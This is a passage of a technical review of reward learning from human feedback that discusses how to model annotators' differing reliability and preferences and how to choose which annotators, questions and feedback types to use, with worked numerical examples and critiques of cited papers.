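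For language models, Liu, Lu and Sun treat x as independent of the question and the candidate answers. β can then reflect how reliable each person is overall, but not how their reliability varies by topic, so Ben would get the same coefficient for medicine and law. Personal traits may not predict much either. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

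### Questions that most people get wrong

Comparing annotators with one another helps when some of them know the answer. But on a hard question, most people may make the same mistake, and then the few who know better look unreliable.

In *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2025) weight individual judgements by their estimated reliability when training the reward model. According to Horter and colleagues, the method adjusts β to the difficulty of the comparison, estimated from signs such as clicks and time spent, or from another model's prediction. In the notation used here, each comparison j has its own coefficient β̂ⱼ, and the predicted log-odds of the answer are β̂ⱼ times the reward gap.

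Signs such as the time spent on a comparison are useful because they provide evidence beyond the answers themselves, but they can be hard to interpret. An annotator who takes ten minutes may have found the comparison difficult or may have been careful, and one who takes ten seconds may have found it easy or may not have been paying attention.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* addresses a known fault in reward models, which often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to annotators who lack the knowledge or time to judge well.

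Differences in difficulty alone could produce this fault. Suppose people value correctness and length equally, at 1 each. Length is easy to see, so they judge it with β = 1 and pick the longer answer 73 per cent of the time. Correctness is hard to check, so they judge it with β = 0.2 and pick the correct answer 55 per cent of the time. A learner that uses β̂ = 1 for everything estimates the value of length at 1 and correctness at only 0.2. If it uses β̂ = 0.2 for the questions about correctness, it recovers 1 for both.

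A low β̂ reduces the influence of each answer, but it also makes the learner infer a larger gap from the same split of votes. Inferring a larger gap is right if people are guessing but dangerous if they share a mistake. Suppose the true gap is 1, but only 40 per cent of answers to hard questions favour the correct option because the wrong one sounds more confident. The table shows the gap the learner infers from 300 such answers, first alone and then together with 100 answers to easy questions about the same thing, 73 of which are right.

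| Data | β̂ = 1 on hard questions | β̂ = 0.2 on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hard | −0.41 | −2.03 |
| 300 hard and 100 easy | −0.07 | 0.62 |

If the data contain only hard questions, lowering β̂ makes the wrong conclusion five times as strong. Including some easy questions changes this, because lowering β̂ then lets the easy questions outweigh the shared mistake. A difficulty estimate therefore helps most when the reward model can learn what people want from easy comparisons and apply it to the hard ones.

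Horter and colleagues object that Singhal and colleagues let reliability depend on the scenario and not on the particular answers. A difficulty score gives a comparison the same β̂ whichever option the annotator picks. Horter and colleagues' own method lowers β̂ only when the preferred answer looks like the product of a bias. They add that Singhal and colleagues judged their method by the reward model's behaviour, such as its sensitivity to factuality compared with length, and did not test whether it corrects cognitive biases. The table suggests that the method could pass or fail such a test, depending on how much of the data is free of the bias.

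### Seven people who want short answers and three who want long ones

So far we have assumed that everyone wants the same thing and differs only in how well they recognise it. Now suppose ten annotators compare short answers with long ones. Seven always pick the short answer, three always pick the long one, and all ten would make the same choices tomorrow.

If the learner gives everyone the same β̂ and estimates one reward function, the 70 per cent of votes for short answers lead it to estimate β times the gap as log(7/3), or 0.85. It would get the same estimate if all ten mildly preferred short answers and each picked the long one by mistake 30 per cent of the time.

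Estimating reliability for each person makes matters worse for the three. As before, the majority sets the direction, so short answers get the higher reward and the three appear to be wrong every time. What follows depends on the method:

- If β can't go below zero, the three get β = 0, and the learned reward reflects only the seven.
- If β can be negative, the learner inverts the three and treats the crowd as unanimous.

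Crowd-BT inverts them too. A model that does this fits the data very well, so checking the fit won't reveal the error.

In a real project, only some of the questions would be about length. Suppose half are about accuracy, on which all ten agree, and the learned gaps are about the same size for both kinds of question. The three then agree with the pooled ranking half the time and get a β of about zero, the same as someone who clicks at random. The learner therefore discards all their answers, including those about accuracy, which were all correct.

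Facts about the annotators don't settle how to interpret this. Suppose the three are all over sixty. In the model by Liu, Lu and Sun, age can change only β, so the model represents older people as unreliable or anti-aligned. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024), a person's context enters the reward function itself, so the model can represent older people as preferring longer answers. Both models can fit the same votes but imply different things about the annotators.

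The example is extreme, but differences of taste seem to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two sets of human preference data and found that annotators' preferences diverged on more than 30 per cent of the examples. It attributes most of the disagreement to individual predilections and not to annotators' errors. More than 75 per cent of the disagreements involved factors such as how complex or wordy an answer was, or how people read a vague request. (The last of these is neither a mistake nor a difference in values, and a clearer request would remove it.)

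### Finding a minority in the votes

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates each person's reliability and combines several people's votes on each query before learning a reward. Hosseini and colleagues report that the method can also identify minority viewpoints, and that every person labelled every query in its experiments.

With complete data like this, a learner can calculate how often each pair of annotators agrees. In the example with questions about both accuracy and length, the three agree with one another on every question and with each of the seven on half of them. Three people clicking at random would also agree with each of the seven half the time, but they would agree with one another only half the time. The pairwise rates therefore distinguish the three from random clickers, although a shared-reward model gives both groups the same β. Twenty shared questions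 are more than enough, because two random annotators have about a one in a million chance of agreeing on all of them.

But a block of people who agree with one another may share a false belief or be saboteurs following the same instructions, rather than a minority with its own wishes. A lone dissenter forms no block. When each comparison goes to only one person, as in the robot experiments with TriTrust-PBRL, the learner also cannot calculate the agreement rates directly.

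### Consistency instead of agreement

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose comparing each person's answers with that person's other answers. They argue that anyone combining annotations should first check whether the annotations express preferences. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated with their own later answers.

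Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view on the matter. A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may come out differently next time. A measurement artefact results from a fault in the task, such as an ambiguous criterion. The fourth kind is a genuine preference, which should survive changes that make no difference to the question. They suggest testing for this in several ways:

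| Test | What the project has to collect | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item in different sessions | Answers with no opinion behind them |
| Framing | Equivalent items in different words | Preferences constructed on the spot |
| Order | Items in random order | People who take the easiest way through the task |
| Interpretation | Several items for each criterion, with data about the annotators | People who understand the criterion differently |

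They applied such checks to two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

These figures show that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Removing people at random would also reverse some close votes, so the filter should be compared with a random cut of the same size. Ghafouri and colleagues do report that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, which carelessness alone would not explain.

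In the seven-to-three example, all ten annotators would pass the time, framing and order tests and keep their full weight. Ana would fail the time test, and Ben would fail it on law but not on medicine.

Consistency tests also miss some problems. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer to save effort would pass the first three tests, as would a saboteur who always picks the worse answer. Annotators can also be consistent while interpreting the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question would not reveal this difference, so their last test needs several items for each criterion.

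Even a careful annotator may choose differently the second time if two answers are almost equally good, so inconsistency doesn't always mean that an annotator is bad. A fair test compares how often an annotator changes their answer with how often other people change theirs on the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on such answers can be defensible.

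### Should dissenters count for less?

There is a strong case for giving outliers less weight when they are likely to be wrong. If the three really were saboteurs, the learner would be right to ignore or invert their feedback, as in the previous section. On questions with a true answer, such as which of two people is older, someone who is often wrong also deserves less weight.

On matters of taste or values, the same reweighting gives people less influence because they want something different. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, argue that a reward model that does not distinguish between people is a poor choice where disagreement is likely, as in training language models. Yet many methods that learn reliability can't distinguish mistakes from differences in preference. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective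 Preference Optimization*, an earlier account of RE-PO, acknowledge that both occur, but in their method either one lowers an annotator's estimated reliability.

The harm to a minority may be out of proportion to its size. Suppose the three want long answers because they have allergies and need to see the ingredients. A short answer harms each of them by 5 units, while a long one harms each of the seven by 1. Long answers are then better overall, because they do 7 units of harm in total and short answers do 15. But we cannot learn this from the comparisons, because people who always make the same choice don't reveal how much they care.

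Keeping the three at full weight doesn't solve their problem either. The pooled reward still favours short answers, and a system that maximises it will give short answers to everyone. If the learner finds a real minority, it has to do something other than adjust weights:

- *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* learns a distribution over reward functions that matches how people's judgements vary. In the example, seven tenths of the weight would go to functions that favour short answers. The method needs neither annotator identities nor predefined groups.
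- Barreto and colleagues describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, and learn the weights for a new person from their feedback. The three would get the same weight for accuracy as everyone else and the opposite weight for length.
- Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, train several reward models and blend them. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the blend depends on the trajectory, so by itself it would not give two people different rewards for the same answer.

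These approaches have the opposite weakness. A model flexible enough to give everyone their own reward function can also treat careless feedback as a real preference, and will then learn to reproduce people's mistakes.

### Data that could tell them apart

Asking annotators a few questions twice can show whether a 70 to 30 split comes from noise or disagreement, which anonymous votes without repeats cannot. If the split is noise and everyone picks the short answer with a probability of 0.7, a person who sees the same question twice gives the same answer 58 per cent of the time. If it is disagreement, with seven people always wanting short answers and three always wanting long ones, everyone gives the same answer both times. With ten annotators and one repeated question each, the chance that all ten repeat their answer is about 0.4 per cent if the split is noise.

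Repeating a question is less useful for separating disagreement from ignorance, because someone with a false belief will repeat it. To tell the two apart, a project could show people the relevant facts and ask again. The table shows the expected pattern in each case.

| | Careless | Guessing | Misinformed | Wants something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question weeks later | Answer often changes | Answer often changes | Same answer | Same answer |
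| Where they differ from others | On all topics | On topics they don't know | On topics they have wrong | Where the disputed feature varies |
| After seeing the facts | Little change | More accurate | Answer changes | Same answer |

The repeats need to be spaced apart, or people will remember their earlier answers. Swapping the two options on the screen also catches anyone who always clicks on the left.

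An annotator who answers ten questions a second time has about a 1 per cent chance of matching at least nine of their earlier answers if they click at random, and a 91 per cent chance if they are consistent 95 per cent of the time. The human annotators in MultiPref gave 184 labels each on average, so ten repeats would add only about 5 per cent to their work. The test is impossible for someone who gives only five answers and never comes back.

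## Is the most reliable source the best one to ask?

A learner that has estimated each source's β can use it to decide which source to ask next, as well as how much weight to give the answers. Asking the source with the highest β, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman did in their experiments on expertise, works well while the learner is still finding out which option is better. It can fail once the learner knows which option is better and needs to find out how much better it is.

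### Expected information gain

Many active learners pick the question whose answer they expect to change their beliefs the most. Ghosal and colleagues measure the change by the KL divergence between the learner's beliefs after the answer and its beliefs before, averaged over the answers the person might give. The average works out as

$$\text{gain}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x, \theta}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x, \theta, \hat\beta)}{P(y \mid x, \hat\beta)}\right]$$

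Here x is the question, y the answer and θ the reward function. The denominator is the probability of the answer averaged over the reward functions the learner still considers possible. The gain is large when these reward functions give high probability to different answers. It is zero when they all give the answer the same probability, even if that probability is close to 1. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

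Because β̂ appears in both probabilities, misjudging a source harms both the learner's choice of query and its interpretation of the answer. Before asking, the learner uses β̂ to predict how informative each answer would be, so a wrong value can lead it to the wrong question or the wrong source. A designer who later finds a better β̂ can correct the interpretation by recomputing the posterior, but cannot recover answers to questions the learner never asked.

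### What mistakes reveal about the size of a gap

Suppose A is known to be better than B, and the reward gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An annotator with β = 10 will almost certainly pick A in both cases, so their answer is almost no help in estimating the gap. An annotator with β = 1 picks A 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if it is 3. For β = 0.1, the figures are 52.5 and 57.4 per cent. The table shows the expected information gain from one answer, in bits. For comparison, it includes the case where the gap is known to be 1 but the better option is unknown.

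| β | Which option is better? | Is the gap 1 or 3? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.00002 |

The most reliable annotator (β = 10) is by far the best at showing which option is better. But for estimating how much better it is, one answer from the annotator with β = 1 is as informative as about 40 answers from the annotator with β = 0.1 or about 3,000 from the annotator with β = 10.

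The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number, gives a more general rule. One answer gives β²p(1 − p) of information about the size of the gap, where p is the chance that the annotator picks the better option. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the corresponding formula for β = 1 and notes that near-certain answers contribute little. As β rises, β² grows but p(1 − p) shrinks, and their product is largest when β times the gap is about 2.4. The most informative annotator is therefore right about 92 per cent of the time. If the gap is so small that everyone is close to guessing, p(1 − p) hardly changes, and the annotator with the highest β is again the most informative.

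Only mistakes that become rarer as the gap grows can help in this way. In the Crowd-BT model, an annotator reverses their answer with a fixed probability, whatever the question. A learner could imitate a less reliable annotator by randomly reversing some of a more reliable one's answers, and it can't gain information by adding random errors to its own data. So the learner never has a reason to prefer an annotator who hits the wrong button one time in ten to an otherwise identical one who doesn't.

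The learner also has to know β, since it can infer only the product of β and the gap from answers alone. Even without β, it can use an annotator's mistakes to infer the ratio between two gaps, which is often enough to make a decision.

### The restaurant experiment

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned this idea into a method for choosing annotators. The method assumes every annotator's β is known. For each question, it calculates how accurate the learner's beliefs would be, on average, if a given annotator answered, and then asks the annotator with the best result. They measured accuracy in two ways, by the expected squared distance from the true reward weights and by the log loss, which is low when the learner gives the true weights a high probability.

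They worked out which β was best for a range of bell-shaped beliefs about a single reward weight. A high β was best when the belief was centred on zero, so the learner had no idea of the weight's sign, and also when the belief was very broad. A lower β, about 1 in some cases, was best when the belief was narrow and lay to one side of zero.

They then simulated a system learning to recommend restaurants from comparisons. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness, and a yes or no for vegan food. There were 21 annotators, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and the system asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. Over 100 runs, choosing annotators by either measure gave more accurate beliefs than always asking the most rational annotator, always asking one with β = 1, or picking at random. The method began with high-β annotators and moved to lower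 values as the system's beliefs became more certain.

Even the "less rational" annotators in this experiment were nearly perfect except on close calls, so the result doesn't show that careless people make good annotators. The reward weights ranged from −10 to 10, which makes the typical gap between two random restaurants about 30. At that gap, an annotator with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero in the test, is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Annotators with β = 4 were too accurate to reveal anything about the size of most gaps. Barnett and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the learned weights rather than regret, so we don't know how much the more accurate weights would have improved the recommendations.

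### When asking has a price

Information gain alone gives a learner no reason to stop asking. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, add a price for each question and a reward for acting. Their model is called a hidden utility bandit. At every step the learner either acts or asks an annotator:

- **Acting** produces an item. The learner sees what the item is and its utility counts towards the learner's total, but the learner doesn't see the utility.
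- **Asking** produces an annotator's comparison of two items. The learner pays the annotator's fee and also loses the chance to act at that step.

All the annotators share one utility function and differ only in β and in their fees.

The main example is a made-up system that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. The student finds papers on applications most relevant (a utility of 8), then benchmarks (5), then theory (1). In the example, 80 per cent of ICLR papers are about applications and the rest are theory, for an average utility of 6.6. ICML has 20 per cent applications and 80 per cent benchmarks, for an average of 5.6, and AAAI averages 3.2. The system can consult three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50.

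Suppose the only unknown is whether application papers are worth 8 or 6, and the system assigns equal probability to each. If they are worth 6, ICML is slightly better than ICLR, by 5.2 to 5.0. Recommending ICLR without asking earns 5.8 per step on average, and knowing the answer would raise this to 5.9. If each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the expected total is 580 without asking, 584 if one question is enough to find the answer, and 578 if it takes two. So the system should ask only if one question is enough.

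Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), approximates this kind of calculation. It keeps a probability distribution over the utilities and over what each action produces, and simulates many possible sequences of actions and answers before each step. Barnett and colleagues' method accounts for only the next answer and leaves out costs.

Freedman and colleagues ran ATS on 20 versions of the conference task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. It earned more than any baseline and learned the most accurate utilities. Some baselines explored at random for the first 100 or 200 steps and then always recommended the conference that looked best. They found the best conference about as often as ATS but earned less, because they spent more steps exploring. When ATS could decide when to ask but not which professor to ask, it usually failed to find the best conference. In a version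 where the professors charged fees, ATS asked less often as the fees rose, and its total reward fell slightly.

These comparisons don't show whether ATS beats always asking the most reliable source. No baseline always asked the professor with β = 50. The explore-first baselines relied on the professor with β = 0.01, who is right only 51.7 per cent of the time even when comparing an application paper with a theory paper. Part of ATS's advantage may therefore come from access to a much better professor rather than from its timing.

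The paper also gives formulas for the number of questions a learner needs, but they can't be right as stated. The upper limit is zero for an annotator who never makes a mistake, and the limit falls as the required confidence rises.

ATS normally takes the β values as given. When they are unknown, Freedman and colleagues estimate them beforehand from comparisons of the same pair, which determines the ratios between annotators. They tested this on two simulated annotators with β values of 0.01 and 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger one was always 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they describe as accurate. But that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, and nearly all of it must be in the estimate for the annotator whose true value is 0.01. An error that large could make a nearly random source look a quarter as rational as a good one, enough to harm the pool in the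 earlier example with sources A and B. ATS could instead estimate each β as it runs, but that makes the planning much harder.

### The vaccine trial

In their other application, Freedman and colleagues replaced the human annotators with COVID-19 tests. The learner gives each patient vaccine A, vaccine B or no vaccine, and sees whether the patient has no symptoms, a cough or a fever. It can also pay for a symptom survey, an antigen test or an RT-PCR test, whose β values are 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 respectively.

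ATS found the best vaccine with few tests. The baselines that explored first also found it, but they used far more tests. A baseline that chose among the three treatments at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than ATS, although it never learned which vaccine worked.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that this baseline did well because it avoided the cost of testing. That is plausible, but the fees were only a small part of what the learner lost by testing. An RT-PCR test cost 0.31, but it also used up a step in which a random treatment would have earned about 6 on average. Suppose again that each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before. A learner that spent its first 21 steps on tests and then always used vaccine A would earn less than one that never tested, even if the tests were free.

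With fees this low, the trial hardly tests the trade-off between cheap and accurate sources. It also doesn't show that noisy tests are useful for measuring gaps. Vaccine A leaves more patients without symptoms than the alternatives and gives none of them a fever. Once the learner knows that having no symptoms is best and a fever is worse than a cough, vaccine A is the best choice however large the gaps are.

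The β values may also be on the wrong scale. If the gap in utility between a healthy and an infected patient is 1, they correspond to tests that are right 59, 79 and 93 per cent of the time. But in the utilities listed for the trial, the gap between no symptoms and a fever is 7.5, which would make even the survey right 94 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the question as well as the annotator

Freedman and colleagues argue that in the conference task it can be better to ask the noisy professor (β = 0.01) than the reliable one (β = 50). The reliable professor always prefers an application paper to a benchmark paper, whether the reward gap between them is 3 or 1. The noisy professor prefers it 50.75 per cent of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25 per cent if it is 1, so in principle the learner can infer the size of the gap from the noisy professor's answers. But it would need about 108,000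 of those answers to tell the two rates apart with 95 per cent reliability, and each run had only 1,000 steps.

It would be much easier to ask the reliable professor whether ICLR or ICML is more relevant on average. ICLR is ahead by 1 if application papers are worth 8 and behind by 0.2 if they are worth 6. Someone with β = 50 would get this right more than 99.99 per cent of the time in either case, so one answer would settle the matter. But annotators in the model can compare only individual items, and in the experiments even the pairs of items were chosen at random. Barnett and colleagues also chose their pairs at random, to isolate the effect of choosing annotators.

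A learner that can choose its questions has less need for noisy annotators, because it can ask a reliable annotator to compare options that are closer in reward. Noisy annotators are still useful if they are cheap or the options are fixed. When the reward gap between options is small, the information in an answer grows with β², so an annotator with half the β is good value only if they charge less than a quarter as much per answer.

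Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the annotator together. They use D-optimal design, a method from statistics that tries to make the region of plausible reward parameters as small as possible. It does so by maximising the determinant of the Fisher information matrix M. Suppose z is the difference between two answers' features, and an annotator with coefficient β compares them. This multiplies the determinant by

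$$1 + \beta^2\, p\,(1-p)\; z^{\top} M^{-1} z$$

The last factor is large for comparisons unlike those already in the learner's data. The factor β²p(1 − p) is the same as before, so this rule can also select an annotator who makes some mistakes. Each annotator has a separate β for each topic, so the learner can send legal questions to a lawyer and music questions to a musician.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, their method makes this region as small as possible. They also report better reward estimates than those from methods that choose only the questions or only the annotators. The theory assumes that the β values are known and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The learner must also estimate p from its current reward function, so its early choices may be poor.

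### Demonstrations or comparisons?

The same calculation applies to feedback types. Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated person the same β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, and calculated the information gain from the best question of each type. Demonstrations were most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low, even though a person giving a demonstration chooses among all possible trajectories instead of two.

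A small example, similar to one that Ghosal and colleagues analyse, shows why. Suppose a person cares about one of two colours, and either likes or dislikes it, which makes four equally likely reward functions. The person can demonstrate any of 20 routes, ten for each colour:

- For each colour, one route seeks it out and another avoids it completely. Someone who cares about that colour values one of these routes at 2 and the other at −2.
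- The other eight routes for each colour are milder. Four of them are worth 1 to that person and four are worth −1.
- Someone who doesn't care about the colour values all ten routes at 0.

The table gives the expected gain in bits from one demonstration and from the best single comparison.

| β | Demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
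| 3 | 1.86 | 0.98 |

At low β, the person picks almost at random, so they usually demonstrate one of the 16 mild routes out of 20, which reveal little about what they want. A comparison can leave those out and offer two extreme routes instead. At high β, the person reliably demonstrates the route that suits them best, which nearly identifies the reward function, while a comparison has only two possible answers and so provides at most one bit.

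A common approach is to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues argue that their results count against doing this automatically, because comparisons may be better from the start for someone who demonstrates badly. They acknowledge that their analysis ignores the time and effort each type of feedback takes. If a demonstration takes ten times as long as a comparison, comparisons give more information per minute at every β in the table.

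### Does β matter more for asking or for interpreting?

Ghosal and colleagues separated the two uses of β̂ by running four versions of an active learner. One used the correct β values both to choose questions and to interpret answers, one used a default value for both, and the other two used the correct values for only one of the steps. They repeated the test with different people:

| True β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops | Default β̂ | Where the correct β mattered most |
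|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10 and 1 | 1 | Choosing questions |
| 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting answers |
| Comparisons highest | Too high for every type | Both |

In the first case, the person was good at comparisons and very bad at demonstrations. A learner with the correct β values asked for comparisons. Interpreting them with a β̂ of 1 underestimated the person's rationality, but the earlier experiments with one feedback type showed that this raises regret only slightly.

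In the second case, demonstrations were the best source, and the learner mostly asked for them even with the default value. Its choice of questions was therefore reasonable, but it interpreted the demonstrations as if the person were ten times as rational as they were. In the third case, the learner needed the correct values both to learn that it should ask for comparisons and to avoid trusting the answers too much.

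The people in the user study resembled the first case, so when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons, much of the benefit of fitting β probably came from asking for more comparisons.
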